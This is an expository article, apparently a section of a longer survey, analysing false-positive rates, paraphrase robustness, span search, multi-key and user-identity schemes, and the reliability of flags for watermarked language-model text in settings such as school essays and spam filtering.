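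These F1 scores overstate how well detection works, because each test used the threshold that gave the best F1, and a detector that flags every text scores 0.67 when half the texts are marked. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, an F1 of 0.83 could mean that the detector catches 72% of marked texts with 1% false positives, or 93% with 30%. The detection rates that Zhao and colleagues measured at a 10% false-positive rate correspond to F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.87, so the newer tests show a similar loss. OpenAI's 2026 tests of textGrain suggest that watermarks in commercial use have the same weakness. Rijo reported that changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%.

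Wong and colleagues also trained two neural networks, one to place the watermark and one to replace the green count in detection. Their system reached an F1 of 0.92 to 0.95 after paraphrasing, but no formula gives the distribution of the detection network's score on human text. They argue that an operator can still control false positives by adjusting the threshold, but the operator has to find that threshold from a sample of human text, with all the limits of calibration.

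### Stricter thresholds need longer texts

A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original phrases, and names and long words often consist of several tokens that stay together. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in June 2023 that this is enough for detection if the text is long. Suppose that editing leaves a green share of γ(1 + ε). As with the surplus that an unlucky key causes, the average score then reaches a threshold z at

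T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. The required length grows with the square of the threshold. It also grows quickly as the surplus shrinks, because halving ε makes the required length four times as long.

The next table applies this to two edited texts at γ = 0.25, one with 35% green tokens and one with 30%. The detector catches about half of such texts at the length where the average score equals the threshold. The table also gives the length at which it catches 90%, calculated with the normal approximation.

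| False-positive rate | Threshold z | 35% green: half caught | 35% green: 90% caught | 30% green: half caught | 30% green: 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 101 tokens | 262 | 406 | 1,017 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 179 | 380 | 716 | 1,483 |
| 3.2 in 100,000 | 4.00 | 300 | 549 | 1,200 | 2,152 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 341 | 604 | 1,364 | 2,370 |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 1 in 100,000 more than triples how long texts must be for the detector to catch half of them. An operator who sets a strict threshold to protect writers therefore misses most short edited texts.

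To test the argument, Kirchenbauer and colleagues paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers from Vicuna. The students had to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and the best could win one of three $100 gift certificates. They removed more of the watermark than GPT-3.5 or DIPPER did, but the average score still passed the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 after about 800 tokens (roughly 600 English words).

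With γ = 0.25, an average that crosses the threshold at 800 tokens implies that about 31.5% of the tokens are green. The detector would still miss about half of such rewrites at that length. The researchers raised δ to 4 for this experiment, so text with the default bias would probably need to be longer.

Machine paraphrasers also make detection harder because they tend to shorten the text. GPT-3.5 sometimes cut it by more than half, and its rewrites of 600-token passages averaged about 300 tokens. Halving the length lowers the average score by 29% even if the share of green tokens stays the same.

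Longer samples do not always make a paraphrased watermark detectable. A rewrite that keeps none of the original pairs of adjacent tokens has no surplus of green tokens to detect, however long it is. If a small surplus remains, it may be no larger than the surplus an unlucky key produces in human text.

### Human text that someone edits

The false-positive guarantee for human text still holds if a person writes an essay and a friend, an editor or a grammar checker then changes it, as long as none of them has the key or uses the detector's results. Under those conditions, the final text is still independent of the green lists.

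The exact test with deduplication flags each possible final version under at most a share α of the keys. Since the edits don't depend on the key, the false-positive rate averaged over all the versions the editors might have produced is also at most α. This holds regardless of the amount or quality of the editing, even if a program simplified every sentence or replaced half the words with synonyms.

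The false-positive guarantee still holds for edited text under the corrected test, which does not count every repeat. If a detector does count every repeat, an edit can raise the false-positive rate by adding repetition, for example when an editor turns a paragraph into a list whose entries all start with the same words.

Editing still changes an individual text's score. Suppose an unmarked essay scores 4.2 by chance under h = 1, and someone then replaces one token in ten. The edits remove the same proportion of these chance green pairs as they would of a watermark's, so the new score averages 0.81 × 4.2, or 3.4. A school that sees the score drop between two versions could therefore mistake an innocent student's revision for an attempt to remove a watermark.

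### A correct flag and a wrong accusation

The false-positive guarantee does not apply when a watermarked model supplies some of the wording, because the null hypothesis is then false and a high score is the correct result. But people often use the result to judge something else, such as whether a student did their own work, which the test does not measure.

#### Essays that a model has polished

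Suppose that a student writes an essay of 800 tokens and asks a watermarked model to improve the language. The model writes the whole essay out again. Where it copies the student's words, the next token is almost certain, so the bias has little effect and about 25% of the tokens are green if γ = 0.25. Where it chooses new words, it has real alternatives. If 60% of these new tokens are green, the detector's results depend on the share of tokens that the model changes:

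| Share of tokens changed | Average green count out of 800 | Average z-score | Chance of a flag at z > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 228 | 2.3 | 5% |
| 20% | 256 | 4.6 | 72% |
| 30% | 284 | 6.9 | over 99% |

If a watermarked model changed one token in five of students' essays, the detector would flag most of them, although the students wrote four fifths of the words and supplied all the ideas. A low p-value doesn't help distinguish such an essay from one the model wrote from a one-line prompt, because a fully generated essay that was shorter or less strongly watermarked could have the same score.

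Translation is a more extreme case. If someone writes an article in Spanish and a watermarked model translates it into English, the model chooses every English word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. People who write in a second language have more reason to use such help, so a rule that treats every flag as cheating could affect them more than native speakers, even though writing style doesn't affect the test.

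Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a false accusation in a classroom is serious, while a correct detection does very little for a student's learning. They are discussing statistical false positives, but the comparison applies equally when a teacher misinterprets a correct flag.

#### Quotations and pasted passages

An article written mostly by a person can be flagged if it quotes a chatbot at length. If a document of T tokens contains a watermarked passage of M tokens and the rest is human text, the document's average score is the passage's average score multiplied by √(M/T). For example, a 150-token quotation that scores 10 on its own gives a journalist's 600-token article a score of about 5, which is enough for a flag even though the journalist wrote three quarters of the text. In a 2,400-token article, the same quotation gives a score of 2.5.

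Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this in June 2023 by inserting marked passages into human documents. For 150 marked tokens in a 600-token document, the paper's introduction reports an AUC above 0.95, but the results section reports one below 0.85 for the same share and length. Wong and colleagues obtained F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.98 for the original scheme in a test of pasted passages. In these experiments a flag counts as a success because the aim is to find generated text wherever it occurs, but the same flag is misleading if the question is who wrote the article. The opposite problem occurs when a long document dilutes a short marked passage below the threshold, and detecting the passage then requires a detector that searches within the document.

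The operator can easily handle attributed quotations by removing everything inside quotation marks and scoring what remains. This doesn't affect the false-positive rate, because the choice of what to remove depends on punctuation and not on colours. It won't help writers who copied a passage from a web page without knowing that a model had produced it, even though they didn't use the model and may only have plagiarised.

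#### Edits that reverse the meaning

The watermark can also survive edits that change a text's meaning. Suppose a model writes a 200-token report that calls a bridge safe, with γ = 0.5 and 160 green tokens, for a score of 8.5. Someone then inserts the word "not". With h = 1, this destroys one pair and creates two new ones. Even if the destroyed pair was green and both new ones are red, 159 of 201 tokens are green and the score is 8.3. The detector still correctly finds the model's watermark, but the report now contains a warning that the model never gave.

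Under the corrected edit-distance bound, someone could replace any 15 tokens in this text, enough to alter several names, dates and figures, and the score would stay above 4. A provider that detects the watermark can therefore conclude that much of the wording probably came from its model, but not that any particular sentence did.

People can also forge a watermark by learning enough of the green lists to fill their own text with green tokens. Researchers published work in 2025 on recognising such forgeries.

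## Searching passages, keys and large collections

The promised false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 applies only to one test of one text under one key. A detector may also search a long document for a marked passage, try many keys, or test a million essays. The more tests it runs, the higher the threshold must be to keep the overall false-positive rate the same. The calculations below assume that the detector counts each context-token pair once.

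### Searching for a marked passage

A marked passage can go unnoticed in a long human document, like the 150-token quotation whose score falls from 10 to 2.5 in a 2,400-token article. In June 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a detector for such cases, WinMax, which scores every continuous span of tokens and reports the highest z-score. If pₖ is the number of green tokens among the first k, the WinMax score is the maximum, over all i < j, of

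(pⱼ − pᵢ − γ(j − i)) / √(γ(1 − γ)(j − i)).

The quotation is one of the spans, so the article now scores at least 10.

Unmarked text also scores much higher under this rule. With γ = 0.25, a run of n green tokens has a z-score of √(3n), so six in a row score 4.2, above the threshold of 4. About 17% of unmarked 1,000-token texts contain such a run, as do 84% of 10,000-token texts. Longer spans with a few red tokens can also pass 4, so the false-positive rate of WinMax is higher than these figures. With γ = 0.5, a run needs 17 green tokens to pass 4, and only 0.4% of unmarked 1,000-token texts contain one.

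A text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 spans. With Bonferroni's correction, a permitted false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000 for the whole text becomes 6 in 100 billion for each span, which raises the threshold to about 6.4. A watermarked passage must then be 2.6 times as long as before to reach the threshold on average. A 2,400-token article has 2.9 million spans, but this raises the threshold only to 6.7, and the quotation still exceeds it easily.

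The threshold of 6.4 comes from the normal approximation, which is least accurate for short spans and extreme scores. With γ = 0.25, 14 green tokens in a row score 6.5, which passes the threshold. But the probability that a given 14-token span is all green is 3.7 in a billion, about 60 times the limit that Bonferroni's correction sets for each span. A detector that computes exact binomial p-values flags an unbroken run of green tokens only if it has at least 17.

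Bonferroni's correction is also stricter than necessary, because overlapping spans share most of their tokens and have similar scores. *WaterSeeker* reports results for WinMax with the false-positive rate limited to 1 in a million per span. A 10,000-token document has roughly 50 million spans, so if they were unrelated, almost every unmarked document would produce a false positive. WinMax flagged only 1.7% of 300 unmarked Wikipedia passages, though that is still 17,000 times the rate for a single span.

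Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore calibrate the WinMax threshold on unmarked text, which automatically accounts for the overlap. The calibration texts must be about as long as the tested document, because a longer document has more spans.

#### When searching helps

Searching reverses the dilution and raises a marked passage's average score by a factor of √(T/M), where M is the number of tokens in the passage and T is the number in the document. This improves detection only if the score rises by a larger factor than the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Bonferroni's correction for a 1,000-token document raises the threshold from 2.33 to 5.49, so searching helps when the passage makes up less than about 18% of the document.

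The June 2023 experiments fit this estimate. The researchers pasted marked passages into human documents of about 1,000 tokens. WinMax did about as well as the ordinary z-test when 25% of a document was marked, and much better when only 10% was. They also tried a test based on the lengths of green runs, which should be unusually long inside a marked passage, but it did no better than the z-test in any setting.

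For very long documents the difference is larger. *WaterSeeker* inserted one marked segment of 100 to 400 tokens into each of 300 Wikipedia passages of 10,000 tokens. The whole-text test missed 98% of these documents. WinMax missed only 19% but needed 27 minutes per document. The paper's own method first looks for regions with unusually many green tokens, then searches only around them. It missed 21% and took under two seconds per document. Both WinMax and this method had a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Searching fewer spans did not lower the rate, because the first step selects the regions most likely to contain a high score.

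A search can also use a fixed set of spans chosen independently of the colours. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, divide the text into consecutive intervals of 32 tokens, then of 64, 128 and so on, and test each interval. If each test has a false-positive rate of τ, they bound the rate for a document of n tokens by nτ. This bound is looser than necessary for a 1,000-token text, which has only 57 complete intervals of these lengths. A Bonferroni correction for 57 tests gives a threshold of 4.9 instead of 6.4.

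However, the intervals seldom line up with the marked passage. The method guarantees only that some interval lies entirely inside the passage and is at least a quarter of its length. In the worst case this halves the average score, so if the passage scores 10, the interval scores about 5, barely above the threshold.

*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) uses blocks of equal length and sets the threshold from the distribution of the highest block score in a completely unmarked text. The threshold needs no Bonferroni correction because it is already based on the highest score across all blocks.

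*FissionGuard* (2026) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported passages that are wrong. A reported passage counts as wrong if its share of marked tokens is at or below a preset limit. This suits an editor who wants most highlighted passages to be correct, but it protects the author of a wholly human document less than readers might expect from the name. Every passage reported in such a document is wrong, so a false discovery rate of 5% allows up to 5% of wholly human documents to contain a false report.

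### Several keys

An operator may also test one text under many keys. In their January 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested giving the model several secret keys and choosing one at random for each output, which makes the green lists harder to learn. For γ = 0.5, they recommended making each word green under half the keys and red under the other half, so that no word appears more often than it should when averaged over many outputs.

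The detector then runs one test per key with Bonferroni's correction, which the group expected to cause "only a minor decrease in power". The correction does not require independent tests, so it is also valid when the operator has deliberately balanced the lists against each other. The table shows the correction's effect, calculated from the normal curve. The second column assumes that the keys give independent scores.

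| Keys tested | False-positive rate if the threshold stays at 4 | Corrected threshold | Text length needed, relative to one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 6.5 | 2.7 |

Correcting for ten keys raises the detection threshold only slightly, and the threshold grows slowly with more keys because the tail of the normal curve falls so steeply. Even a WinMax search under 1,000 keys, which makes 500 million tests on a 1,000-token text, needs a z-score threshold of only 7.4 under the normal approximation. If an operator forgets the correction, the false-positive rate quickly exceeds the promised one as the number of tests grows.

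The same arithmetic applies when a school sends each essay to several companies' detectors. If five detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1%, up to 5% of unmarked essays receive at least one flag. No company can correct for this, because none knows how many other detectors the school has used.

### Watermarks that identify the user

Some watermarks encode the identity of the user who requested the text, so that a provider can trace spam to an account. The detector computes a score for every possible identity and flags the text if the highest score exceeds a threshold. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, showed that the false-positive rate rises with the number of identities unless the operator raises the threshold, which causes more missed detections.

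Their main analysis concerns the Gumbel-max watermark. In unmarked text, each token contributes a random score with an average of 1, and the detector averages these scores over T tokens. For K identities and a threshold τ, the false-positive rate is at most

1 − (1 − exp(T(τ(1/e − 1) + 1)))^K.

The inner exponential bounds the chance that one identity scores above τ. If the identities' scores are independent, subtracting this bound from 1 and raising the result to the power K gives a lower bound on the chance that all K identities stay below τ.

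The formula correctly describes the effect of K but greatly overstates the rate. For T = 200, K = 1 and a threshold of τ = 1.6, which Fu and Russell use in one example, the bound is 10%. Their proof first derives a tighter inequality, which gives 5 in a trillion for the same case, and then replaces a logarithm with a simpler but much larger expression. An operator should therefore use the exact distribution to set the threshold.

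In experiments with Guanaco-7b, the measured false-positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 identities to 29.5% with 2,000. These rates are high partly because Fu and Russell tuned the threshold separately for each of 11 sets of texts, in which the share of marked texts ranged from 0% to 100%, and then averaged the results. When nearly all texts are marked, the most accurate rule is to flag everything, including the unmarked texts. The increase with the number of identities is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

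Their proposed fix, Dual Watermark, separates detecting the watermark from identifying the user. A hash of the preceding tokens assigns each position to one of two watermarks. One is the same for all users and is used to detect whether text is marked, while the other encodes the user's identity. Detection then takes a single test, however many users there are. With half of the positions assigned to each watermark, the false-positive rate fell from 23.1% to 10.9%. A hybrid version, which requires high scores on both watermarks, reached 9.2%. However, the share of texts for which the system gave a completely correct answer, including the user, also fell slightly, from 75.4% to 71.5% for Dual Watermark.

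Fu and Russell found the same problem in a relative of the green-list scheme that divides the vocabulary into several blocks instead of two. Each position of the encoded message determines which block the model favours, and the detector looks for the most frequent block. A longer message leaves fewer tokens per position, so the surplus a block can gain by chance gets larger. Dual Watermark reduced the false-positive rate of this scheme from 12.0% to 1.8%.

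Using half of the tokens for detection lowers the average z-score by 29%, so Dual Watermark is not always better than Bonferroni's correction. If every token carries an equally strong signal, Dual Watermark needs shorter texts only when there are more than about 4,000 identities at a permitted false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000, or more than about 20 at a rate of 1%. A provider with millions of users therefore gains from the separate detection watermark, but a company with a few hundred employees and a strict threshold would do better to use all the tokens for identity and correct for the number of tests.

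### How many tokens came from the model

A publisher may want to know how many tokens of a flagged passage came from the model. *Detecting Is Not Counting* (Chen, 2026) introduces CountScan, which gives a lower bound on the number of matches in every passage of a document. A match is a context-token pair that the assistant returned at some point under the key. All of these bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so an auditor can choose any passage after reading the document.

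Chen designed CountScan for the Gumbel-max watermark but also tested a version for green lists with γ = 0.25, which is easier to follow:

1. The detector starts at some token with the number 1. It multiplies by 2.5 for each green token and by 0.5 for each red one. An unmarked token multiplies the number by 0.25 · 2.5 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 1 on average.
2. In unmarked text, the chance that such a product ever reaches 20,000 is at most 1 in 20,000. For 1,000 possible starting points, these chances add up to at most 5%.
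3. For a chosen passage, the detector removes green tokens one at a time until the product falls below 20,000. The number it has removed is the certified minimum.

A passage with 24 green and six red tokens has a product of about 55 million. The product falls to 36,000 when the detector removes eight green tokens and to 15,000 when it removes nine. CountScan therefore certifies at least nine matches. If only eight tokens had come from the assistant, the other 22 would have had to reach a product of at least 36,000 by chance.

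In the 1,000-token example, CountScan corrects for the 1,000 starting points, whereas Bonferroni's correction has to allow for all 500,500 spans.

Chen also tested an uncorrected method, which applied a bound meant for one passage chosen in advance to whichever passage had the highest count. This method claimed too many matches in 56.4% of human documents with one model and 70.8% with another, while CountScan did so in at most 0.2%. On generated texts of 1,000 tokens, CountScan certified an average of 59% and 62% of the tokens as matches with the two models.

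#### What no count can certify

A reliable count must be low if the same final text could have arisen with few matches. Suppose a writer asks the assistant for a suggestion at every word but always keeps their own draft. In Chen's simulations, the suggestion agreed with the draft at about 40% of positions, and each of these counts as a match. The writer would have produced the same text without the assistant, so no valid method can distinguish text written with these suggestions from text written without them. CountScan certified almost none of these matches.

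Even when a text has a clear watermark, a reliable count may reveal little. In one of Chen's models, the assistant proposes the writer's own word half the time. If 60% of the positions are matches, no reliable count can guarantee more than 20% for every possible history of requests. If the writer may ask a second time with different alternatives, their own word comes up at two thirds of the positions, and some histories with 60% matches then leave nothing to certify. In simulations where writers kept most of their draft, a detection test found the watermark in at least 80% of documents, but CountScan certified only 10% to 18% of the matches.

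A certified match also does not prove that a model wrote the text. The human documents in the experiments contained 11 to 17 matches on average, partly because the models had generated the same Project Gutenberg boilerplate under the same key. The guarantee holds only if nobody uses the key or the detector's results to edit the text. When a simulated editor could query the detector, CountScan overcounted the matches in every document.

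The evidence for green lists is only experimental. Chen calls this version a diagnostic and says that it "does not claim a validity theorem". The test used documents with 300 generated tokens between two human-written passages of 350 tokens each. This version certified 28.6% of the matches with one model and 27.6% with the other, roughly half the share that CountScan certified for Gumbel-max on different documents. The certified count was too high in at most two of 200 documents per setting. Replacing a fifth of the generated tokens at random reduced the certified share to under 4%.

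### A million essays

Even a single test per text produces many false positives in a large collection. Among a million human essays, a detector with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 flags about 30, and one with a rate of 1% flags about 10,000. The operator would need a z-score threshold of 5.3 to keep the chance of any false positive among the million below 5%. That threshold corresponds to a rate of 1 in 20 million per essay, far lower than any rate researchers have measured.

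How many of the flags are correct depends on how common marked text is. Let π be the share of tested texts that carry the watermark, β the power of the detector and α its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged texts that are really marked is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

The table compares a lenient detector with a strict one. The lenient detector catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, which is close to OpenAI's results for 200-token psychology passages. The strict detector wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts and catches 50% of marked ones, though the 50% is an assumption.

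| Share of texts that are marked | Flags that are correct, lenient detector | Flags that are correct, strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 63% |

If 1,000 of a million essays are watermarked, the lenient detector correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags almost 10,000. The strict one correctly flags 500 and wrongly flags 30. The proportion of flags that are correct depends on how many essays carry this particular watermark. That number can be small even where AI use is common, if most students who use AI choose a model with a different watermark or none.

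The strict detector's advantage depends on its actual false-positive rate. A repetitive format can raise that rate to 0.3%, as it did in the ice hockey report. If all the essays had such a format, the strict detector would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the million, and only 14% of its flags would be correct.

These percentages describe all flagged texts together. A text that scores far above the threshold is more likely to be watermarked than one that barely exceeds it, so a detector that reports the exact p-value gives a school more information than one that reports only yes or no.

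#### Schools and spam filters

If a wrong flag does h times as much harm as a correct one does good, flagging is worthwhile only when more than h/(1 + h) of the flags are correct. A school that considers a false accusation 100 times as harmful as a correct detection is useful therefore needs more than 99% of its flags to be correct. The lenient detector does not reach that level in any row of the table, and the strict one reaches it only when at least about 1% of the essays are watermarked.

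Students also submit many essays. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who writes 40 essays without a model has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once, if the results are independent. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, the chance is 0.1%.

A platform that filters spam can accept more errors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a social media company could use the watermark as one signal among several and explain its limits in the terms of service. If a flag only sends a post to a second check, a mistake causes a short delay, and h may be close to 1. Flagging is then worthwhile if more than half of the flags are correct. When 10% of posts carry the watermark, the lenient detector easily meets that condition and catches more spam than the strict one.
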